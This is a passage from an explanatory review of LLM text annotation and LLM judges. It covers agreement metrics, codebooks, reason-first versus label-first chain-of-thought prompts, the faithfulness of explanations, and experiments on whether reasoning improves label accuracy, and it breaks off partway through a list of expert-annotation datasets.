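# Chain-of-thought prompting as a check on LLM annotation, and where it fails

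## LLM annotation, agreement and chain of thought: the basics

Annotation means assigning a label or score to an item, such as a comment, an essay or a chatbot's answer, by following written instructions. Large language models (LLMs) now do much of this work because they can follow instructions in plain English and label far more items than any team of people could read. Users often ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. They hope that this will improve the labels, or that someone who reads the reasoning can catch the bad ones, but each of these benefits needs its own evidence.

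### One comment, from codebook to label

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, whether each of more than a million comments was toxic. One of them, which a reader posted under a news article, was "You're lecturing a fence post."

A codebook is the set of written instructions that define the labels (other fields call it guidelines, a rubric or a policy). The short codebook used here defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the reader leave a discussion. A very toxic comment is hateful or aggressive and very likely to make the reader leave. The other two options are "hard to say" and "not toxic". The prompt described Haiku as a careful content moderator and contained the four options, the comment and a request for a single letter. Haiku's output was limited to five tokens (a token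 is a word or a piece of one), and Yue and Vance had switched its reasoning off. Haiku labelled the comment toxic.

To check that label, we compare it with a reference label, a human label that usually comes from experts or a majority vote. Here, crowd raters had already answered the same question, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters chose "toxic" or "very toxic". None of the fence post's raters did, so Haiku's label counts as an error.

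*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) points out that a mismatch has three possible explanations: the model is wrong, the human label is wrong, or the codebook allows both readings. The comment does compare somebody to a fence post, and a reader who found that disrespectful could cite the codebook's wording. But when Yue and Vance changed "You're" to "They're" and kept the comparison, Haiku labelled the comment not toxic. Its original label therefore looks much more like a quirk of the model than a defensible reading.

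### Accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Researchers score a model over many comments because one comment reveals little about how well it annotates. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's label matches the reference label. Accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, gives the standard warning that if 90% of the texts belong to one category, a model that assigns every text to that category is 90% accurate.

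Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement two annotators would reach by chance. Suppose a human and a model label the same 100 comments. The human marks 20 as toxic and the model marks 30, with 15 comments in both sets.

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: toxic | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Human: not toxic | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 comments, or 80%. Now imagine that each had kept its own rate of toxic labels but handed them out at random. Both would say "toxic" on 0.20 × 0.30 = 6% of the comments, and both would say "not toxic" on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%. That makes 62% agreement by chance alone. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the pair actually covered:

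κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 80% agreement here is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The human also thought that half of the 30 comments the model labeled toxic were fine.

In the real data, the crowd labeled 7.6% of the news comments toxic and Haiku labeled 22.3% toxic. Based on the error rates that Yue and Vance report, Haiku's accuracy is about 80%, the same as in the example, but its kappa is lower, at only 0.25, because with so few toxic comments chance agreement is already around 73%. A model that always answered "not toxic" would be 92% accurate and have a kappa of zero. Individual humans don't agree very closely either. A single crowd rater has a kappa of 0.43 when compared with the majority of the comment's other raters.

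Kappa pools all the items, so it cannot show where the errors fall. Among comments that the crowd thought non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words, compared with 6% and 10% for a single rater. Replies deeper in a thread address someone more often, so under Haiku's labels toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while under the crowd's labels it falls by 0.12. A researcher who trusted the model would have published a finding with the wrong sign. Higher agreement would not necessarily have prevented this. Yue and Vance prove that, on this corpus, labels with a kappa of 0.9 and as many flagged comments as the crowd's could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

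### Who relies on these labels

Social scientists use LLM labels to measure stance, ideology or hate speech in collections of text too large to read. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) observe in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* that the validity of published findings now depends on such labels.

Social media companies label posts to decide which to remove. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to hand more than 90% of its review work for some kinds of content to AI by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that by late November Meta employees were telling the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take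 down posts that should stay up. Meta answered that in its latest tests the newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Counting such errors requires first deciding whose labels to use as the reference.

Grading written work is also annotation, where the rubric is the codebook and the grade is the label. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, GPT-5.4-mini graded written case solutions that human reviewers had graded blind. Its kappa with the reviewers on pass or fail was 0.60. Its grades differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points, which is less alarming than it sounds because the highest and lowest reviewer grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The researchers also tested whether the model could replace a human reviewer, using one expert's grades as the reference. The model passed this test on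 solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by LLMs.

Finally, AI developers need to grade their own models' output. A language model that scores or compares answers is called an LLM judge. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes LLMs that evaluate model-written text from LLMs that annotate other text, and asks researchers to say which they are using. Both apply written criteria to a text and return a label or score, so most problems with one can also occur with the other. Judges have some additional problems, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists two well-documented ones: they favour text they generated themselves, and when they compare two answers, the order affects their verdict.

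LLM judges became popular because of an early result, cited in the same paper, that showed over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat. Choosing randomly between two answers would give about 50% agreement, so this is good but not overwhelming. Agreement is weaker in specialist work. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), LLM judges and clinical specialists made the same head-to-head comparisons of AI tools. They generally agreed on which tool was best but differed on the rest of the ranking. Two of the better judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, had average correlations with the specialists of 0.467 and 0.267.

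### How good LLM annotators are

The current enthusiasm for LLM annotation dates largely from *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023). ChatGPT and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, used the same codebooks to label tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. Trained political science students provided the reference labels, and accuracy was measured only on texts where two students agreed. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers', and each of its labels cost less than a third of a cent.

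The agreement between runs also drew attention. Two runs of ChatGPT at the default setting agreed with each other 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two trained annotators. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two runs of one model share its systematic errors. A model that always mistakes "you" for an insult will make that mistake in both runs. The 2023 result also shows only that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers, which is a lower standard than outperforming careful readers.

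Nakamura and colleagues used a more demanding standard. They took 14 text-classification tasks from published political science studies, drew 100 texts from each, and gave identical codebooks to 13 LLMs and three attentive non-experts (themselves, PhD students in political science). They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but works for any number of annotators. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement.

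On the seven tasks where the humans agreed best, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, reached between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 with one another and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44 with them. The models therefore do badly on roughly the same tasks as people. The same pattern holds for individual texts. On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the average model matched a student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when they disagreed.

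They also recruited five subject experts for two of the tasks and 165 crowd workers across all the tasks. For each task, they picked the ten texts on which the LLMs agreed most and the ten on which the LLMs agreed least. The table gives the percentage of each group's labels that matched the experts' labels.

| Compared with the experts | Texts on which LLMs agree | Texts on which LLMs split |
|---|---|---|
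| Other experts | 93.3 | 60.0 |
| PhD students | 90.0 | 55.5 |
| LLMs | 89.5 | 56.4 |
| Crowd workers | 68.3 | 65.8 |

On the easy texts, LLMs perform close to the experts and much better than the crowd. On the hard texts, the experts do not agree with each other, and the LLMs no longer do better than the crowd. These numbers are rough because they come from five experts and 20 texts per task, so I would not put weight on the crowd's apparent advantage in the last column.

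The crowd's apparent advantage in the last column may well be noise. The students worked without training or discussion, so a trained coding team would probably agree more than they did. "As good as people" here means as good as careful people who have only the codebook.

The codebook is therefore the obvious thing to improve. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) calls it the main way to improve quality once LLMs do the labelling, because it has to supply the expertise that human annotators used to bring. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one task, sorting Cold War policy advice by whether it dealt with an adversary's domestic politics. Clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised agreement among the human annotators from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Two of the smaller models got worse, apparently because they couldn't handle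 the longer instructions.

Averages also hide tasks on which LLMs fail. Ibrahim and Zaki reran 18 social science tasks from a 2023 evaluation on 19 current LLMs. They scored the models by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 100 and weights rare and common labels equally. GPT-4 scored 17.5 on figurative language in 2023, and the best 2026 model scored 92.5. The score for detecting misinformation rose from 26.9 to 83.9. But the best LLM scored 31.4 on rating empathy in peer-support conversations, below the 33.3 of random guessing, while a much smaller model trained specifically on that task scored 71.6 in 2023. Nobody could have predicted this from the other scores, which is why Törnberg insists that researchers validate a model for each new task.

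### Chain of thought

A label alone doesn't show a reviewer why the model chose it. Yue and Vance traced Haiku's errors to the word "you" by rewriting thousands of comments and labelling them again, but few users of LLM labels will do that much work. Reading the model's reasons would be far easier.

Chain-of-thought prompting comes from two 2022 papers, neither of them about annotation. Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out, and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more reasoning problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was often enough without the examples. The text a model writes this way before it answers is its chain of thought. A language model produces text one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it, so reasoning written before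 the label becomes part of the input from which the model produces the label. An explanation written after the label, known as an after-the-fact rationale, cannot affect it.

Researchers who use LLMs for annotation quickly took up chain-of-thought prompting. Gilardi and colleagues had suggested trying it next, and by 2024 Törnberg was recommending it for certain tasks. He also suggested asking the model to justify its label wherever it differed from the human coders', to make the codebook more precise.

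Since then, developers have trained reasoning models to write a long chain of thought by default, and the user can often turn the effort up or down. Yue and Vance allowed Haiku five tokens per comment in their main run, and up to 2,048 in a variant with reasoning at high effort. More reasoning takes more compute and can backfire. In Ibrahim and Zaki's first pass, two models used up their token allowance on reasoning and often returned no label.

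### Three separate questions

Suppose Haiku had reasoned about the fence post before it answered, and written that the comment belittles another person and is therefore disrespectful.

To test whether reasoning makes labels more accurate, researchers only need to score labels produced with and without it against reference labels. They don't need to read the reasoning.

Chain-of-thought reasoning might help identify wrong labels, even when it doesn't change any of them. This depends on whether features of the reasoning, such as hedging or a misquoted rule, appear more often beside wrong labels than beside right ones. If they do, the reasoning could be useful even with no effect on overall accuracy, because a person could check only the doubtful labels, say a tenth of the total.

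Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually determined the label. The imagined explanation reads well and fits the codebook, but it would apply just as well to "They're lecturing a fence post", which Haiku labeled not toxic, so it must leave out whatever led to the different labels. A reviewer who had only the explanation would probably have approved the label. The explanation might still be useful if it led the reviewer to notice that the codebook never says whether a mild jibe at a third party counts as disrespect.

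## How prompts ask for reasoning before or after a label

A user who wants both a label and reasons has to choose which comes first. The user could send Haiku either of the prompts below for the comment about the fence post. The prompts differ only in the order of the last two instructions.

Reason-first:

> A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Comment: "You're lecturing a fence post." Explain in two sentences how the definition applies to this comment. Then write "toxic" or "not toxic".

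Label-first:

> A comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Comment: "You're lecturing a fence post." Write "toxic" or "not toxic". Then explain in two sentences how the definition applies to this comment.

### What the order changes

Only the reason-first prompt lets the explanation change the label. A short formula shows how.

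Let x be the item together with its prompt, r the reasoning and y the label. The probability that a reason-first prompt leads to label y is

p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The sum is over every piece of reasoning the model might write. Each term is the probability of label y given that reasoning, p(y | x, r), multiplied by the probability that the model writes that reasoning, p(r | x).

Suppose that in 60% of runs the model writes about the insult, then answers "toxic" in 95% of those runs. In the other 40% it writes that the insult is mild, then answers "toxic" in 20% of those runs. The overall probability of "toxic" is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65.

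A single run samples one r and then a label instead of computing this sum, so the user sees one of the two arguments and no sign that the other was almost as likely. To estimate the 65%, the user would have to run the prompt many times and count the labels.

With a label-first prompt, the model picks the label y directly from the input x, then samples an explanation r from p(r | x, y). Because the explanation is conditioned on the label, it will usually support whichever label the model picked.

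Researchers ask for reasoning either before or after the label. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) documents in its appendix a prompt that required GPT-4 to score two chatbot answers from 1 to 10 on the first line and explain the scores on the next.

The prompt told GPT-4 to avoid bias in the explanation and not to let the order of the answers sway it. The explanation came after the scores, so if GPT-4 noticed such a bias while explaining, it would be too late to correct them. The warning itself might still help, because GPT-4 received it before scoring. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a nearly identical prompt.

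The judge prompt in *PopAlign* (2024) asks for reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the user's question, compares both chatbots' answers with it, corrects their mistakes, and then picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". A helpfulness prompt from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, also puts the explanation before the answer.

### "Think step by step" and worked examples

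The simplest way to ask for reasoning before a label is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This can take two calls to the model. The first produces the reasoning, and the second repeats the prompt with that reasoning attached and asks for the label. The added sentence doesn't specify what to reason about, so any such guidance has to come from the codebook.

The other 2022 design puts worked examples in the prompt. *Enhancing Text Annotation Through Rationale-Driven Collaborative Few-Shot Prompting* (Wu, Wang and Jia, 2024) compared chain-of-thought prompts with ordinary few-shot prompts, which show the model a few labelled examples. Averaged over five open-weight models, chain of thought raised accuracy on two-way sentiment from 76.9% to 78.7%. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points on five-way sentiment, news topics and Wikipedia categories.

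Their own method runs in rounds, and each round's prompt includes the label and rationale from the round before. So even a rationale that the model wrote after its first label comes before its second. The method scored 1.4 to 3.1 points higher than few-shot prompts that also used the most similar labelled examples. But because each prompt includes the earlier label as well as the rationale, a mistake can carry over from one round to the next.

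Worked examples need explanations, and writing them by hand takes time. He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, had a model write them, in a method they call explain-then-annotate:

1. The researchers give ChatGPT the task description and an example with its correct label, and ask why that label is right. One example pairs the search query "google data studio sharepoint" with the keyword "sharepoint migration tool file share", and the label for their relevance is "Bad".
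2. They put the examples, explanations and labels into a prompt.
3. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, uses that prompt to label new items.

The paper tests this on three tasks with two labels each: whether a keyword is relevant to a search query, whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no. The table shows accuracy in percent on the test items, next to the paper's figures for human annotators.

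| Task | Humans | No examples | Examples with labels only | Examples with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword relevance | 71.5 | 70.0 | 67.8 | 75.6 |
| Word sense | 80.0 | 59.8 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| Yes/no questions | 89.0 | 84.3 | 89.1 | 89.2 |

He et al. conclude that their method matches or beats human annotators on all three tasks. Their table supports this for two of them, but on word sense the model is 11 points behind. The explanations added almost nothing on the yes/no questions, where labelled examples alone were enough for the model to match the human annotators.

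The large gain on keyword relevance probably has little to do with reasoning before the label. ChatGPT's explanations open by stating the correct label, so a model that copies their format will label first and explain afterwards. When He and colleagues deleted that opening sentence so that the examples gave reasons first, accuracy fell slightly, to 74.8%. Hiding the correct labels from ChatGPT while it wrote the explanations lowered accuracy more, to 72.8%. The explanations seem to help in the way a better codebook would, by showing how the rules apply to real cases.

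A person can also help write the worked example. In *Collaborative Human-AI Risk Annotation*, Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2024) built CHAIRA, a tool for a common task in qualitative research, in which coders sort comments into categories and discuss their disagreements. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label comments "civil" or "incivil". Their most elaborate prompt was a two-stage few-shot chain of thought.

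In the first stage, the model receives the definition of incivility, six categories with examples, and an instruction to work step by step. A researcher reads the answers and picks a comment that the model wrongly labeled civil. In the published case, the comment accused a politician of "puffing and boasting" before an election. The researcher told the model that disparaging remarks can be implicit and asked what it thought, and the model changed its label to "incivil". In the second stage, the researcher includes that whole conversation in the prompt for new comments.

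| Prompt | Agreement with the human coder | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 66% | 0.26 |
| With definitions | 72% | 0.48 |
| With definitions and examples | 78% | 0.54 |
| Two-stage chain of thought | 86% | 0.71 |
| Two human coders, from an earlier study | 88% | 0.76 |

The last prompt nearly reaches the human level, but it adds both a step-by-step instruction and a human correction, so the gain can't be attributed to reasoning alone. The sample also appears to be only 50 comments, so the increase from 78% to 86% would be a difference of four comments.

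Some of the explanations were useful. With the few-shot prompt, the model labelled "What is your solution?" incivil and cited insults that appeared only in the prompt's examples, so anyone who read the explanation could see the mistake. But Park and colleagues also found comments whose label stayed the same while the reasons changed with the prompt. The model wrote about tone when it was given only the instruction, and about the defined categories when it was given the definitions.

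### Evaluation steps written from a rubric

All the designs so far produce reasoning about a particular item, or at least show the model examples of it. In G-Eval, a widely used method for grading model-written text, "chain of thought" means a list of general grading steps. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) starts with a task description and a criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary on a scale from 1 to 5. It then adds the line "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model continue. For coherence, the model wrote three steps: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.

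The model writes these steps once, before it has seen any summary. The researchers then paste them into the prompt for every summary, which ends with a form for "scores ONLY". In the notation above, r is the same for every item, and the model writes no reasoning about the individual summary. The steps are part of the rubric, so they can't show a reviewer why one summary got a 2.

The final score is an average of the possible scores, weighted by the model's probability for each. If a summary has a 10% chance of a 2, a 60% chance of a 3 and a 30% chance of a 4, its score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran each prompt 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead.

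G-Eval compared its scores with human ratings using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). With GPT-4, the average correlation was 0.514 with generated evaluation steps and 0.500 without them. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered it to 0.401, so the choice of model mattered far more than the steps. *Towards the Holographic Characteristic of LLMs for Efficient Short-text Generation* (2026) still uses G-Eval to evaluate chatbot replies, again with generated steps and a score from 1 to 5.

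### Order as a setting, and models that reason anyway

Some grading tools let the user choose the order without rewriting the prompt. One is Evals, OpenAI's open-source framework for testing language models, in which a second model can grade the first one's answers. *Decoding OpenAI Evals*, a guide from the software vendor Portkey, describes three settings. With `cot_classify`, which the guide lists as recommended, the grader reasons and then answers. With `classify_cot` it answers and then explains, and with `classify` it only answers.

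OpenAI's official guide to the framework also advises letting the grader reason before it judges, and its sample prompt for grading a joke reads "First reason step by step, then answer yes or no". The guide recommends checking the grader against human evaluation before using it at scale. According to a copy of the framework's documentation hosted by Spice AI, contributors add the choice a human would have made for each item, and the software reports how often the grader made the same choice. A user could run that check under each setting and keep the order that makes the grader match the human choices more often.

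OpenAI now recommends its hosted evaluation product instead. That product's label grader has documented settings for the possible labels, the passing labels, and the model, but not for whether the reasoning comes before or after the label.

A reasoning model reasons before it labels, whatever order the prompt asks for. Given the label-first prompt from the start of this section, it writes its chain of thought, then the label, then the two-sentence explanation. The formula still applies, but r is now the chain of thought, which the user may never see. The visible explanation is still an after-the-fact rationale. To get a label without prior reasoning, the user has to switch reasoning off in the model's settings, as Yue and Vance did with Haiku, but some models don't have that option.

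Vendors still tell users to collect explanations. Microsoft offers a label grader that returns an explanation with each label, and recommends running it on o3-mini, a reasoning model. Arize, which sells evaluation software, recommends in *Evidence-Based Prompting Strategies for LLM-as-a-Judge* asking every type of model for explanations because they help with auditing, but considers reasoning models too slow and expensive for most grading. How useful the explanations are for auditing depends on how well they reflect what determined the labels.

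### When the request itself changes the labels

The largest experiment on the question found that asking for an explanation can shift the labels a great deal, even when the prompt asks for the label first. The evidence covered so far suggests that this order is a safe way to collect explanations.

Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, varied whether a prompt defined the labels, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was long or concise. They tested every combination, using 16 prompts per task (eight for sentiment, which had no definitions to add). ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B labelled four datasets with each prompt, producing 362,928 annotations.

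The first outcome was compliance, the share of outputs from which a script could extract a valid answer. Asking for an explanation often raised it. Falcon's compliance rose from 34% to 55% when it labelled how one tweet responds to a rumour in another, and from 39% to 64% on the framing of news headlines. PaLM 2's rose from 78% to 92% on the sentiment of film reviews. In one example, Falcon answered only "(0.5)", but when asked to explain, it wrote a sentence that named the class the number belonged to.

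Asking for an explanation had a mixed effect on accuracy. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct labels without the request, then with it, averaged over the other features.

| Task | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 labels) | 71.3 → 71.2 | 82.7 → 81.1 | 32.3 → 23.2 |
| Sentiment (5 labels) | 46.1 → 36.2 | 50.3 → 55.7 | 23.0 → 34.1 |
| Rumour stance (4 labels) | 59.6 → 63.7 | 62.6 → 60.0 | 7.4 → 7.3 |
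| News frames (9 labels) | 67.0 → 54.9 | 56.3 → 68.0 | 31.2 → 41.9 |

The same request lowered ChatGPT's score on news frames by 12 points and raised PaLM 2's by about as much. Some of these comparisons are shaky because Atreja and colleagues scored only the compliant outputs. PaLM 2 complied on about a fifth of the headlines, so its 68% score comes from a small and possibly unusual subset. ChatGPT complied more than 90% of the time on every task, so its losses are harder to dismiss.

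The drop in ChatGPT's sentiment accuracy came with a large change in its labels. It called 20% of the reviews neutral without an explanation and 54% with one, compared with 18% in the human labels. The share of positive labels fell from 38% to 18%, and the share of negative ones from 42% to 27%. Human annotators had found positive and negative reviews about equally common, so a researcher who used the labels given with explanations would report that opinion was mostly neutral and otherwise leaned negative. On toxicity, asking Falcon for an explanation raised the share of comments it called toxic from 78% to 92%, compared with 17% in the human labels.

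The long prompts required the answer on the first line and the explanation on the second. An explanation on line two can't have changed a label on line one, but the request for it could have, because the request is part of the input. Some of the concise prompts left the order open, so some models may have explained first, and the published figures combine both prompt lengths.

Atreja and colleagues say the cause is unclear and suggest it could be the models' architecture or training. "Neutral" may be an easy label to justify, but that wouldn't explain why Falcon moved towards "toxic".

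Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, where GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rated arguments as low, medium or high on qualities such as clarity. Adding "and explain your reasoning" to the question noticeably changed the scores, most of all for PaLM 2 with the instructions written for experts. In their pilot tests, the same request had made GPT-3.5's ratings more consistent from run to run. That consistency is a reason to ask for reasoning, but it doesn't show that the new ratings were better.

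These models date from 2023, and the size and direction of the shift may be quite different in current ones. Anyone who labels a whole dataset without explanations and then adds a request for them to audit a sample still has a problem, because the audited labels come from a different prompt and may not match those in the dataset. Labelling a few hundred items both ways and comparing the label counts would reveal a large shift. The auditor can instead ask for explanations of the original labels in a separate call, which cannot change the labels but yields only after-the-fact rationales.

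## Whether reasoning first makes labels more accurate

Reasoning before labelling makes LLM judges much more accurate when they have to work something out, such as whether a program is correct. When the task is to recognise a topic, a tone or a type of contract clause, most experiments find small gains or losses in accuracy. These results are hard to interpret because many of the experiments are too small to detect a difference of one or two percentage points, and models often reason even when researchers tell them to answer directly.

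### Answers that the judge has to check

The cleanest test takes one model and switches its reasoning on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small versions of Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. Each model chose the better of two chatbot answers to a user's request. The pairs came from RewardBench, a public test set that records which answer is better. Each model judged every pair in both orders, so always choosing the first answer would score 50%.

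The table gives the accuracy in percent of the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters.

| Kind of request | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with a rubric | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 19 points on difficult chat and on mathematics and code, and by one point on ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95% of the time. It took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. Putting seven labelled examples in the prompt took seven to nine times as much computation and raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 10.5 for reasoning.

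Safety is the category most like annotation with a codebook, because a policy determines whether the chatbot should have refused. Even long reasoning may not supply a rule that the prompt leaves out. A written rubric raised safety accuracy by 11 points, while reasoning raised it by only 3.5. The gap was larger for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose safety score rose from 71.6% to 84.5% with the rubric but only to 71.7% with reasoning.

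Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran the same kind of comparison with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench and two other sets of answer pairs. Reasoning again helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy (the next section explains why). In the individual cases they read, mathematics and code required the judge to check intermediate steps, whereas on factual recall the judge usually chose the same answer with or without reasoning. The possible benefit also shrank as the models grew, because larger models were already more accurate without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router, a small program that decides whether to use reasoning for each item.

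Code gives the strictest test because unit tests can settle which answer is right without relying on anyone's opinion. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of answers to programming problems. In most pairs, one program passes every test and the other fails at least one. An LLM judge has to pick the correct program without running either, so it has to work out what the code would do with particular inputs. If the model writes down a variable's value after each step, it can use that value in the next step, which it can't do when it has to answer immediately.

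The reasoning models in their test did far better than the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1% and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.9%, while every non-reasoning judge stayed below 60%, not far above guessing. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 65.6%, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically to judge scored 56.4%.

This gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the experiment compares different models, and the reasoning models are mostly newer and may understand code better. The prompt for general-purpose models also told them to write their own solution first and compare the candidates with it, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which counts as non-reasoning and scored 59.1%, had a chance to reason too. Jiang and colleagues therefore came closer to comparing a short chain of thought, written on request, with a long one that developers had trained into the model. The experiments that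 turned reasoning on and off in Qwen 3 are smaller, but they are better evidence that reasoning itself helps.

A small model that reasons can match a large one that doesn't. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning on scored 84.0% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, matching GPT-5.6 without reasoning. It took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop. A decision model of the same size, which scores a fixed set of options in a single pass and writes no text, took 0.7 seconds. At those speeds, a million judgments would take almost four years with the reasoning model and eight days with the decision model.

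When the prompt supplies the correct answer, the judge has much less to work out, and extra reasoning seems to make no difference. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models a difficult exam question, the verified answer and another model's answer, and asked whether the other model's answer was correct. Their average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort from medium to low didn't change it. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the reference label was the judges' own majority verdict wherever at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort agreed. The comparison between effort levels is still informative. On 429 of the 600 items, all ten models returned the same verdict at both levels and with every prompt. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it shows only that low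 effort was as accurate as medium effort.

### Topics, sentiment and sarcasm

Most annotation tasks don't involve calculation or tracing code. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested models on five such tasks: identifying the topic of a news item, the type of answer a question calls for, the sentiment of a film review, whether a tweet is ironic, and whether a tweet is sarcastic. One prompt asked for exactly one label, and the other added "Let's think step by step". The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the five larger models gained or lost with the added sentence, averaged over five runs.

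| Model | News topic | Question type | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Kimi K2 | +1.9 | +2.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.9 | +0.7 |

Accuracy rose in 13 of the 25 cells and fell in 12. It rose by an average of 0.4 points overall, but only because of DeepSeek; the other four models lost an average of 0.3 points. Accuracy on sentiment hardly changed, probably because every model already labelled about 94% of the reviews correctly.

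Scores for irony and sarcasm changed more, and Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective language. But the sarcasm scores of their four small models suggest that reasoning brought their accuracy closer together rather than consistently improving it. Reasoning raised two models' scores, from 28.6% to 50.1% and from 32.1% to 58.6%, barely changed the third's, from 55.5% to 55.9%, and lowered the fourth's from 77.5% to 56.2%.

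A score of 28.6% on a task with two labels is much worse than tossing a coin. A model can only do that badly by applying one label far too widely. Reasoning probably changed how readily these models called a tweet sarcastic, rather than how well they could tell sarcasm from sincerity. That would resemble the experiment by Atreja and colleagues in the previous section, where asking ChatGPT for an explanation moved a large share of its sentiment labels to "neutral". Even after the gain from 28.6% to 50.1%, the model did no better than a coin toss, so the gain doesn't by itself show that reasoning taught it to understand sarcasm.

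### Expert annotation in finance, law and biomedicine

Expert annotation looks like a better case for reasoning, since the instructions run to pages and the annotator has to apply them. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, took 200 items from each of five datasets that experts had labelled:

- the relation between two names in a financial document, with 22 labels
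- whether a sentence about monetary policy points to easing, tightening or neither
- the type of a contract clause, with 32 labels
- the function of a paragraph in a court decision, with seven labels
- the role of each segment in the abstract of a paper about COVID-19, with five labels

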